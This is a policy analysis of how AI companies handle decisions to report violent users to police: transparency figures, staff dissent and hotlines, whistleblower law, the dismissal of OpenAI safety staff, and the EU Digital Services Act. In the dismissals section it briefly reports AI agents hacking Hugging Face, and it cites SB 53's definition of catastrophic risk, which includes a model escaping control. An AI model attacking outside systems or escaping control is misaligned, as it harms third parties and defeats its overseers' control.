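Social media companies have published such figures for longer and are better at measuring errors. Meta, TikTok, Snap, Discord and Reddit have released data on appeals or on decisions they reversed. Meta has gone further by checking samples of its own removals. In its *Integrity Reports* for the third quarter of 2025, it estimated that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct.

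Meta and Snap also estimate what they miss by sampling the posts that people view, including posts that nobody flagged, and working out what share break the rules. An AI company could get a similar estimate by checking a random sample of unflagged conversations, but a person would then have to read private chats that gave no cause for suspicion. Having a model read them first would reduce the intrusion, although it might miss the same violations that the flagging software missed.

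Smaller companies sometimes define their terms more clearly than large ones. Jodel, a German social app, counts enforcement actions separately from affected accounts in its *July 2025* report, because one account can receive several bans. OpenAI's child safety report has no separate count of users.

The five large social media companies all publish the number of government requests they receive, including emergency requests. Those totals exclude cases where a company calls the police on its own initiative. Outsiders can compare companies' unprompted disclosures mainly through reports to the CyberTipline, because NCMEC publishes each company's annual total. But a high total can mean that a service has many abusers or that it looks for them carefully.

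### What the totals leave out

The Tumbler Ridge case would have been almost invisible in OpenAI's statistics. The company made no referral in June 2025, so the case would not have been counted as one. No police force had asked about the user, so it would not have appeared among the government requests. The EU report would not have covered her because she lived in Canada. The Decoder reports that about a dozen employees had debated whether to call the police, but none of the tables OpenAI published for that year would have shown that there was a case to discuss.

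The total number of referrals can hide large differences in how companies decide whom to report. In an invented example, two companies each refer 200 users in a quarter. The first had 250 serious cases, and its managers overruled investigators twice. The second had 5,000 serious cases, and its managers overruled investigators 300 times. Both would publish the same total, although the first may be reporting people too readily and the second may be ignoring its own experts.

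The number of reports also doesn't show what happened after the company made them. If police found a real danger in 150 of the 200 cases, the company's threshold might be too high, because more dangerous cases probably fall just below it. If police found a real danger in only 40, the threshold might still be reasonable, depending on how officers treated the other 160 people. A company can't publish these results unless police share them, but it can publish how often it asked for them and how often it got an answer.

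Disagreements are easier to count because the company needs no outside help. It could publish the number of cases in which an investigator recommended a referral and a manager refused. Managers could keep that number low by discouraging such recommendations, but if a company reported thousands of serious cases and no disagreements, readers would at least have reason to ask whether this had happened.

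## How employees can object

An investigator who thinks a manager wrongly closed a case can keep arguing, appeal to someone more senior, use an anonymous hotline, try to reach the board, or go to a public authority or the press. Some OpenAI staff reportedly argued for calling the police in June 2025, but no public account describes any of them trying another route before the Tumbler Ridge attack.

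| Route | Who receives the objection | Can they reopen the case? | What protects the objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument within the team | Colleagues and their manager | Yes | Company policy and goodwill |
| Appeal to a senior officer | A department head or the chief executive | Yes | Company policy, and the law if someone may have broken it |
| Anonymous hotline | Usually compliance staff | Only by passing it to someone who can | Anonymity and company policy |
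| Board committee | Directors | In principle | Company policy, and sometimes the law |
| Public authority | A regulator, prosecutor or police force | No, but police can act on the danger themselves | Whistleblower law, if the report qualifies |
| Press | Journalists, then everybody | No, but publicity may push the company to | Very little in the United States |

### Hotlines and board committees

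Arguing with a manager or appealing to a senior officer takes minutes, and either can get the decision reversed. But the senior officer may already have taken part in that decision, which is partly why companies set up hotlines.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sorts complaints into misconduct and AI safety concerns. A complaint about a wrongly closed case is probably an AI safety concern, since that category includes insufficient safeguards against known misuse and weaknesses in monitoring. It could also be a misconduct complaint if a manager knowingly ignored the company's written referral threshold.

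OpenAI handles an employee's report differently depending on whether it is labeled misconduct or a safety concern. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator and promises an update within 30 days. A safety concern has no deadline and gets no formal investigation. The compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. If managers had read the Tumbler Ridge messages and listened to the investigators, compliance staff could have found nothing wrong with the process and left the case closed.

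OpenAI also tells staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is sensible advice for research disputes, which can last months without anyone getting hurt, but it is much less helpful to someone who thinks a user is about to shoot people.

OpenAI's compliance staff may pass a safety concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Employees have no stated right to go to the committee directly. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists this among the policy's gaps, along with the lack of an appeal and doubt about whether an employee could go to court to enforce the promise of no retaliation. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders who raise concerns, still considered the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company.

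In April 2024, OpenAI introduced a hotline, the Integrity Line, that staff can use without giving a name. The company says it cannot trace them through metadata. Anonymity offers less protection when the dispute is about a single user. If a dozen people discussed the case and three wanted to call the police, a manager who hears of the complaint can narrow its likely source to those three.

Contractors can use the policy too, but they must go to their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. Many moderation contractors have signed secrecy agreements, which may make them reluctant to tell anyone.

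Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks from its models, so it would not help with a case like this. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the executive in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. Other internal policies, which were not public in December 2025, cover other kinds of wrongdoing. Anthropic also committed to monitoring how well its reporting system works, which OpenAI's policy does not mention.

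The remaining companies disclose less. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private. According to AIWI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs by January 2026 either.

### What the law protects

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing for which an employer may not legally retaliate. Most of the relevant laws cover lawbreaking or very large dangers, and wrongly closing a case about one violent user often involves neither.

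| Law | Who it protects | Does a dispute over one violent user qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Only if it involves a suspected breach of law |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly staff who handle catastrophic risks | Almost never |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Possibly |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Only if closing the case may have breached EU law |
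| US federal proposals | AI employees, and contractors in one version | Possibly, if Congress passes them |

California law matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. The state's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a government agency or a superior about something they reasonably believe breaks the law. Providers are legally required to report apparent child sexual exploitation, so an investigator who believes the company knowingly failed to file a CyberTipline report has a strong claim to protection. Investigators don't have a strong claim if they believe the company should have reported a planned shooting, because federal law permits that report but doesn't require it.

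Investigators may have a way round this. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a California appeals court held that the general law can also protect reports of lawbreaking by third parties. An investigator could argue that the user had already committed a crime, such as making a criminal threat or soliciting a murder. That argument fails when the user has only described a plan, which is when staff are most likely to disagree.

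SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, covers dangers as well as breaches of law, but only dangers from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition might cover a user who is getting expert help with a nerve agent, but it excludes a man planning to shoot 60 people with a rifle, however much a chatbot helped him.

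The protection for reports of catastrophic risk is also limited to employees responsible for dealing with "critical safety incidents", such as harm from a model that escapes control. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, says this group is not clearly defined. The group might not include someone who investigates individual users.

SB 53 is stronger on procedure. According to the text on FindLaw, large developers must offer an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, less than three weeks' pay for the response analyst OpenAI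 advertised for. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

LawAI notes that New York's law covers significant harm to even a single person, whether or not any law was broken. An investigator in New York could argue that the company's decision to stay silent created a danger to a named victim. The company would presumably answer that the user created the danger.

The EU directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in a range of fields. OpenAI's summary of it, in an appendix for European staff, also describes limited circumstances in which an employee can go public, including an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". That sounds much like OpenAI's own referral threshold. But the report still has to concern a breach, so an employee would first need to show that EU law required the company to act. Such an employee could use the anonymous channel that the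 European Commission has run since 2024 for insiders at the largest online platforms.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the bill would protect AI staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" threat to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody broke the law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own version. All three were still proposals in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues thought the protections were most likely to get a vote as part of the defence bill, which Congress has to pass.

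Federal employees already have this protection, and courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. In the case of a US Park Police chief who had warned about understaffing, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. All three factors would favor protecting an employee who reported a user's credible plan to attack a school next week. But a court might not treat a user's plan as a danger from AI, so it would help if Congress specified whether the protection covers a company's failure to act on what its systems found.

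Going to the press or an outside expert is the riskiest choice. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says California whistleblowers are protected when they tell the government or people inside the company, but not when they tell private organisations or journalists (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Bullock was commenting on three safety staff whom OpenAI had just dismissed: the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and the programme manager Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The dispute is the clearest recent evidence of what can happen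 to safety staff who deal with outsiders, although it did not concern referring users to the police.

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI added that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations the three had made and was still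 committed to outside evaluation.

OpenAI has not named the information or the rules. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI did not directly answer when asked which policies the three had allegedly violated. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. They deny leaking details of new model designs to the news site The Information, and write that they don't believe they ever went beyond the mandates of their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They say that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak worked on it, and that he tried to follow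 them as they stood. Balesni was seeking agreement between companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. They say that he discussed this work with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter says that she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but that the department didn't. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that its reason was the way he communicated with METR. The three asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

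The letter accepts that Balesni shared material with outsiders and that Wang opened an email she shouldn't have. The two accounts differ on whether this broke the rules in force, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed other people for it. OpenAI could have answered the first question by telling Balesni and Wang which rule each of them broke and when. Its silence may reflect legal caution or respect for their privacy, but it leaves colleagues unsure what is allowed.

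Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. Koch co-leads AIWI and campaigns for stronger protection. Koch assumes that this was the kind of sharing OpenAI had promised, but that is disputed.

An investigator whose case has been closed has good reason to be careful about asking an outside threat assessor for a second opinion. That would mean showing the assessor a user's messages, and OpenAI's policy lists both unauthorised disclosure to third parties and improper handling of user data as misconduct.

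### Earlier objectors

Other OpenAI employees have had mixed results. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before the agents' attacks, two employees emailed top executives about poor monitoring of models during testing, and that the executives did not act.

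Sophie Zhang, a Facebook data scientist who looked for fake political accounts, came closest to being an investigator whose cases nobody takes up. She first raised her concerns inside the company. Zhang told the Guardian in 2021 that she had reported a network of fake accounts supporting the president of Honduras, and that Facebook took nearly a year to remove it. Facebook dismissed her in 2020, citing poor performance. She turned down a severance payment of about $64,000 because it required her to promise not to disparage the company, and later gave evidence to a British parliamentary committee. Facebook disputed her account of its priorities.

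Before leaving Facebook in 2021, Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents, which reached the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. In her complaints to the SEC, she had to argue that Facebook had misled its investors, because the SEC doesn't regulate child safety or hate speech. Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram while the Journal was publishing its articles, and Haugen testified to the Senate soon afterwards. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said her claims misrepresented the company.

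Haugen had more effect than most objectors, but she was challenging research findings and company policy. She did not need to expose one person's private messages, and she could still achieve her purpose after a delay of several months. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that companies sometimes dismiss whistleblowers as disgruntled employees, a charge that is easier to answer with thousands of documents than with one ambiguous conversation.

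Reporting internally first is normal but not always safe. According to AIWI, 75% of successful SEC whistleblower cases in 2021 began with an internal report, and so did 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. The second figure suggests that a written promise of no retaliation is weak protection by itself. It doesn't mean that most people who report internally face retaliation, and it may be high partly because a company has little chance to punish someone whose report it never hears about.

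### Urgent cases and private chats

None of the formal routes is fast enough for an imminent threat. If an investigator reports a closed case to OpenAI's hotline on a Friday evening, even the deadline for misconduct reports gives the company until Tuesday to acknowledge it. SB 53 requires monthly updates, the EU directive gives companies up to three months to tell the person who made the report what action they have taken, and a regulator's inquiry can take years.

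The investigator could call the police personally. Under OpenAI's policy, staff are always free to report concerns to outside authorities, including law enforcement, without telling the company first. But the policy's examples concern wrongdoing by OpenAI, and a manager could treat a call about a user as improper handling of user data. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act is written for providers, so it may not cover an employee who acts against the provider's decision. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by adding a sentence to its policy that states whether staff may make such a call and how much they may disclose.

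Proving afterwards that the concern was justified is just as awkward. A journalist or regulator will want to see why the investigator was worried, but the evidence is a private conversation with someone who may have been writing a novel. If the investigator is wrong, publishing the conversation would harm the user more than a discreet police visit would. Leaving out identifying details protects the user but may weaken the evidence.

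It is better for an employee to tell a regulator which records to demand than to hand over the chats. California's attorney general has already sent OpenAI a subpoena in an inquiry into cybersecurity. An official with the necessary powers could use a case number and a date to ask for the file, and a court could settle any privacy dispute. This works for finding out whether a company habitually ignores its investigators, but it is far too slow to stop an attack.

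### What would help

**A recorded dissent** is the easiest remedy to provide. The US State Department has had a Dissent Channel since 1971, through which diplomats can send written objections to senior officials and expect a reply. About 1,000 used it in 2017 to oppose President Trump's travel ban, but the administration kept the ban. An AI company should likewise expect a recorded dissent to change few decisions at the time. It is more useful later, when an auditor or a court wants to know whether anyone objected. The possibility of a recorded dissent may also make a manager think harder before signing off on a decision.

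A second reviewer with the power to refer would do more. In the earlier invented example of 100 dangerous cases and 1,000 harmless ones, a manager with a veto would block 219 cases that the investigator wanted to refer, 9 of them dangerous. A second reviewer, as accurate as the other two, could decide those 219 cases instead.

| Who decides | Dangerous cases referred | Dangerous cases missed | Harmless cases referred |
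|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 90 | 10 | 300 |
| Investigator, with a manager's veto | 81 | 19 | 90 |
| The same, with a second reviewer for disputed cases | 89 | 11 | 153 |

The company would catch nearly as many dangerous cases as if the investigator decided alone, while reporting about half as many harmless people. The second reviewer would read only a fifth of the cases. The results would be worse in real disputes, because people tend to disagree about the cases that are hardest to judge. The second reviewer would also need to answer to someone other than the manager who refused. The remedy would still miss the 10 dangerous cases in which the investigator saw no danger.

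Letting employees bypass a superior helps only if they do it in time. Many hospitals let nurses summon an emergency team without the treating doctor's approval. In the MERIT trial (2005) of 23 Australian hospitals, introducing such teams greatly increased emergency calls but did not clearly reduce cardiac arrests or unexpected deaths. One likely reason is that staff often did not call even when a patient met the criteria. Investigators who fear annoying their manager might also hesitate, so the company could send every disputed case to the second reviewer automatically.

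The deadline for a reply should depend on the danger. When an investigator believes an attack is imminent, a few hours would be reasonable. Someone would need to be on call at night and at weekends, and the referral should go ahead if nobody answers in time. Compliance staff could keep their 30 days for less urgent questions, such as whether managers keep closing the same kind of case.

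## What the EU Digital Services Act requires

The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires some online services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety, whereas US law mostly leaves that choice to the company. In the EU, the law may therefore support an investigator who thinks a manager wrongly closed a case. It is unsettled whether the reporting duty covers private conversations with a chatbot. Most of the Act's other safeguards are for users whose posts or accounts a company has restricted, so they do little for the people a user might attack.

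The DSA's duties depend on what a service does and how many people use it.

| Type of service | What it does | Main duties, by article |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediary service | Transmits or stores other people's information | Yearly transparency report (15) |
| Hosting service | Stores information that users provide | Statements of reasons (17), notification of suspected crimes (18) |
| Online platform | Hosts information and spreads it to the public | Internal complaints (20), outside dispute settlement (21), extra reporting (24) |
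| Very large platform or search engine | Reaches at least 45 million people a month in the EU | Risk assessment (34), audit (37), data access (40), reports every six months (42) |

A very large platform has to meet all of these duties. A very large search engine has to meet those in the first and last rows, but not necessarily the others, because it may not be a hosting service or an online platform. Small firms are exempt from the yearly report and most of the platform duties, but not from Articles 17 and 18.

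### The duty to notify the authorities

Under Article 18, a hosting service that learns of information "giving rise to a suspicion" of a crime that threatens life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities and give them all the relevant information it has. The crime may have already happened, be under way or be likely to happen, so a planned attack qualifies.

Recital 56 is part of the DSA's explanatory preamble, which guides courts but does not create duties by itself. It gives human trafficking, child sexual abuse and terrorism as examples of suspected crimes to report. A company may learn of a suspected crime from somebody's report or from its own voluntary checks, which would include the scanning that AI companies do. The circumstances known to the company must "reasonably justify" the suspicion. Its report should include the content, when it was published (with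 the time zone), an explanation of the suspicion, and whatever the police need to identify and find the user.

The DSA's threshold is lower than OpenAI's, which requires an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Under the DSA, a reasonable suspicion is enough, and the danger does not have to be imminent. A user who seriously discusses attacking his old school in three months could meet the EU test but not OpenAI's. Neither test normally covers people who are a danger only to themselves, because suicide is generally not a crime.

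The company has to notify the EU country concerned. That can be the country where it suspects the crime, or where the suspect or victim lives or is staying. If a French resident uses a chatbot in Belgium to plan an attack on somebody in Germany, all three countries qualify. A company that cannot identify the country with reasonable certainty can notify the police where it has its EU base, the EU police agency Europol, or both. OpenAI offers its services in the EU through an Irish company, so in that case it would notify the Irish police or Europol.

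The US Stored Communications Act may prohibit a company from sending conversations directly to a foreign police force. A US company might then have to choose between delaying a report that EU law requires and relying on another exception to the Act, such as the user's consent.

### What Article 18 leaves open

The DSA requires "prompt" notification but sets no deadline in hours or days, and it doesn't specify when a company becomes aware of a threat. If awareness begins when a person reads the conversation, a case can wait in a review queue for a week before the duty applies, and a company with too few reviewers would have fewer duties than one with enough. If a software flag is sufficient, the duty could apply to thousands of conversations that turn out to be harmless.

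It is also unclear whose suspicion counts. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had lived in France and Article 18 had covered her conversations, OpenAI's explanation that it found no credible and imminent planning would not have been enough, because the duty requires neither imminence nor a plan. But some employees reportedly saw a warning of real violence, and management disagreed. A regulator would probably judge whether the messages themselves reasonably justified a suspicion, which would make management's opinion less important. The actual case fell outside the DSA because the shooter lived in Canada and the DSA covers services offered in the EU.

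The DSA does not require companies to carry out general monitoring of users and, under Recital 56, provides no legal basis for profiling them to detect possible crimes. A company can therefore limit what it must report by looking less carefully, as US companies can with child abuse material.

The penalties encourage companies to report more of what they do find. A company that breaches the DSA risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but Article 18 sets no matching penalty for reporting a harmless user. Data protection law still applies and may discourage careless reports. If companies took "suspicion" to mean any doubt at all, they would report many more harmless users.

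### Reasons, complaints and outside dispute settlement

Article 17 requires a hosting service to give a user a statement of reasons if it removes their content or suspends their account for breaking the law or the service's rules. The statement must include the facts the company relied on, the law or rule the user broke, any use of automated tools, and ways to challenge the decision. Online platforms also submit these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission, the EU's executive.

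Article 17 requires a company to explain a ban to the user, but not a police referral, which isn't among the restrictions the article covers. The company also doesn't have to explain a decision to close a case and leave the account alone. If it bans someone and notifies the police on the same day, it must explain the ban by the time the ban takes effect. The explanation need not mention the police, but it could still warn a suspect that officers may be coming. The company could delay the ban until the police have acted, but the user could keep using the service in the meantime.

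Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain, free of charge, about removals, suspensions and closed accounts. People who reported illegal content can also complain if the platform did nothing. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, which can't be fully automated. The right to complain would help somebody who reported a threatening public post, but would rarely help with a private chatbot conversation.

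Users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. Under Article 21, the body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The process costs the user little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. The decision is not binding, so a platform that loses can still keep the account closed.

Neither article gives a user a right to challenge a referral to the police.

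### What the public reports must contain

Under Article 15, companies must publish yearly counts of government orders, reports of illegal content, their own moderation measures and users' complaints. They must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Article 24 requires online platforms to add the number and outcomes of disputes submitted to out-of-court settlement bodies. Neither article requires a count of notifications under Article 18, or of cases where a company considered notifying the police but decided against it.

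The largest services must report every six months. Very large platforms must also disclose how many people moderate content in each official EU language, along with their qualifications and training. Article 42 requires this only of platforms, so OpenAI could publish everything required of ChatGPT as a very large search engine without revealing how many people review flagged conversations or which languages they read.

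### How the annual audit works

The annual audit under Article 37 must cover the company's compliance with all the DSA duties that apply to it, including Article 18 for hosting services.

1. The company chooses an auditor and pays for the audit. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited subjects in the previous 12 months. After ten consecutive years, the company has to change auditors.
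2. The company gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance.
3. The auditor works out where it is most likely to reach a wrong conclusion, then designs tests for each duty, as the European Commission explains in its notes on the audit rules.
4. The company provides the relevant data, opens its premises and answers questions. It must not try to influence the result.
5. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". It has to explain why it could not audit something.
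6. The auditor gives an overall opinion. If this is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes and a timetable.
7. The company has one month to respond in writing. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures.
8. The company sends the audit and its response to regulators. It must publish both within three months of receiving the audit, but may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages from the public version.

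A positive conclusion means the auditor has "reasonable" assurance of compliance, which is less than certainty. Auditors usually test samples, so they can miss a rare but serious mistake.

### What the audits found

The first 19 services published their audits at the end of 2024. According to the Dutch technology journal Compact, every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 services received a negative overall opinion. The adult webcam site Stripchat received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments.

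Compliance looks worse in these overall opinions than in the individual conclusions. KPMG (2026), an accounting firm that carries out some of the audits, calculated that positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. YouTube's first audit covered about 65 obligations, and at the 2025 rate of 6%, a service with that many would have about four negative conclusions. The overall opinion is therefore a poor guide to whether a company follows Article 18.

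Auditors examine compliance with Article 18. X (2024) published its first audit, by FTI Consulting, which covered Article 18, internal complaints and outside dispute settlement. Google (2024) published YouTube's first audit, which covered Article 18 and most of Article 20. It listed users' right to choose an outside dispute body as not applicable, probably because hardly any certified bodies existed yet.

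X's second auditor gave a "positive with comments" conclusion on the information X provides about outside dispute bodies. X responded that the auditor had recommended no changes and had acknowledged that X had processes in place. But an auditor can confirm that a complaints page exists and that staff know what to do without finding out whether staff would make the right decision in a difficult case.

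An audit can miss failures to report under Article 18 if it checks only the notifications a company sent. Suppose a company sends 40 notifications to the police in a year and closes ten other cases that it should have reported. An auditor who checks the 40 notifications may find that every one was prompt and complete. The auditor could find the ten missed cases only by also reading a sample of closed ones. Article 37 gives auditors access to all relevant data, so they could ask for such a sample.

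### Criticism of the audits

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, draws attention to the benchmarks that platforms define for themselves. The DSA doesn't define "promptly" in Article 18, for example, so a company could decide that 72 hours is prompt and then pass an audit by meeting its own target. The "positive with comments" grade exists partly to let auditors comment on a weak benchmark, but a company that receives it can still be in compliance.

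Another concern is that companies choose their own auditors. FTI Consulting gave X negative conclusions on several subjects that the Commission was already investigating, including how X managed risks to society. X then replaced FTI, while every other company kept its auditor, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). This doesn't prove that X was punishing FTI, but other auditors could reasonably conclude that a harsh report might cost them a client.

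The DSA Observatory also contrasts FTI's approach with that of EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which carried out most of the early audits and were trying to establish a different norm for subjects under investigation. Holding back can be justified, because the Commission may have evidence that an auditor hasn't seen, and a private firm's conclusion could complicate an official inquiry. KPMG, which has a commercial interest in the audits' reputation, acknowledges in its comparison of the audits that Commission investigations constrain the overall conclusions, but presents the results as a steady improvement.

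The Commission's notes on the audit rules are stricter, because they call for a conclusion on each obligation, but Article 37 lets an auditor explain why it could not reach one. If auditors rely on that exception whenever the Commission opens an investigation, the public will learn less about the subjects that most concern regulators than about others.

KPMG found that the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published their second-round audits by December 2025.

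### Data for researchers

Article 40 lets outside researchers study the largest services without relying on the companies' auditors. National regulators can approve researchers who belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public security, or the companies' measures against them. The researchers must also publish their results free of charge.

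A company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide. Nonprofit researchers don't need full approval to get data that anyone can already see on the service.

The approval route is already in use for AI products. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes how the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is using it to study whether Google's AI summaries harm news sites by taking away their readers. A researcher could similarly ask how many conversations about violence reviewers escalated each year and how many the company reported to the police. These totals would not require access to private messages. The company might object that the totals would help attackers avoid detection, but that argument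 is much stronger against disclosing its detailed criteria than against disclosing yearly counts.

### Enforcement so far

In December 2025 the Commission imposed the first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. It found that X's paid verification badge was misleading, its advertisement database was inadequate, and X had obstructed researchers' access to public data.

Later cases have also focused on how services are designed and run. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an overview for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, highlights children's safety and addictive design. The European Commission (2026) listed a preliminary finding against TikTok among its news for November 2026. After such a finding, the company can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission rules.

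In another case in November, Meta promised to make it easier for people to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram and to complain about moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*. This is evidence that the Commission enforces the complaint rules, although Meta's services had already been through two rounds of audits by the time the Commission accepted the commitments.

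On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) criticises Meta for not learning from earlier experience over four annual risk assessments, and suggests changes including better training and resources for human reviewers. The Commission could apply the same reasoning to a company that repeatedly overlooked one kind of violent threat. So far, though, it has examined patterns that affect millions of people, and none of these cases concerns a failure to notify the police under Article 18.

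### Whether the DSA covers ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to come under the stricter rules (The Straits Times, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU (Southern, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, 2026), which is three and a half times the threshold.

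The designation was in force by December 2026, but the additional duties had not yet taken effect. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with them, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Its first six-monthly report under the stricter rules is due within two months of that date. If the audit follows the timetable used for the first 19 services, the public will see it around spring 2028.

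The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but also answers without searching. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the designation may leave most conversations uncovered. A request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a discussion about whom to vote for may not. By the same logic, a conversation about wanting to attack a school might fall outside the stricter rules unless ChatGPT searched the web during it.

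Vermeulen and Lemoine, who have argued since 2023 that the DSA can cover ChatGPT, read it more broadly. Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they think the chat function may count as a related system. This seems plausible to us because users no longer have to choose between searching and chatting. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules*, points out that ChatGPT automatically determines when to search. An auditor who examined only the searches would see disconnected parts of many conversations. But the Commission has not publicly confirmed Vermeulen and Lemoine's reading.

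Article 18 covers hosting services of any size. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine doesn't determine whether it is also a hosting service.

The argument for treating ChatGPT as a hosting service is that hosting means storing information that users provide, at their request, and ChatGPT saves users' messages and uploaded files so that they can return to them. The argument against is that storage is a minor part of a service whose main purpose is to generate answers, which don't come from the user. Stan makes the related point that the Commission avoided the "platform" label because it would have implied that a chatbot's output is somebody else's content, for which the company might escape liability.

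That objection is weaker for threats of violence, where the evidence is mainly what the user typed, which is clearly information the user provided. A regulator could treat ChatGPT as hosting the user's messages without accepting that OpenAI merely hosts the chatbot's replies.

| OpenAI service | Likely status under the DSA | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search | Very large search engine | Risk assessment, audit and data access from January 2027 |
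| Private conversations | Unsettled, possibly hosting | If hosting, statements of reasons and notification of suspected crimes |
| Public catalogue of GPTs | Possibly an online platform | If a platform, complaints and outside dispute settlement as well |
| Developer forum | Probably an online platform | The same as for a platform |

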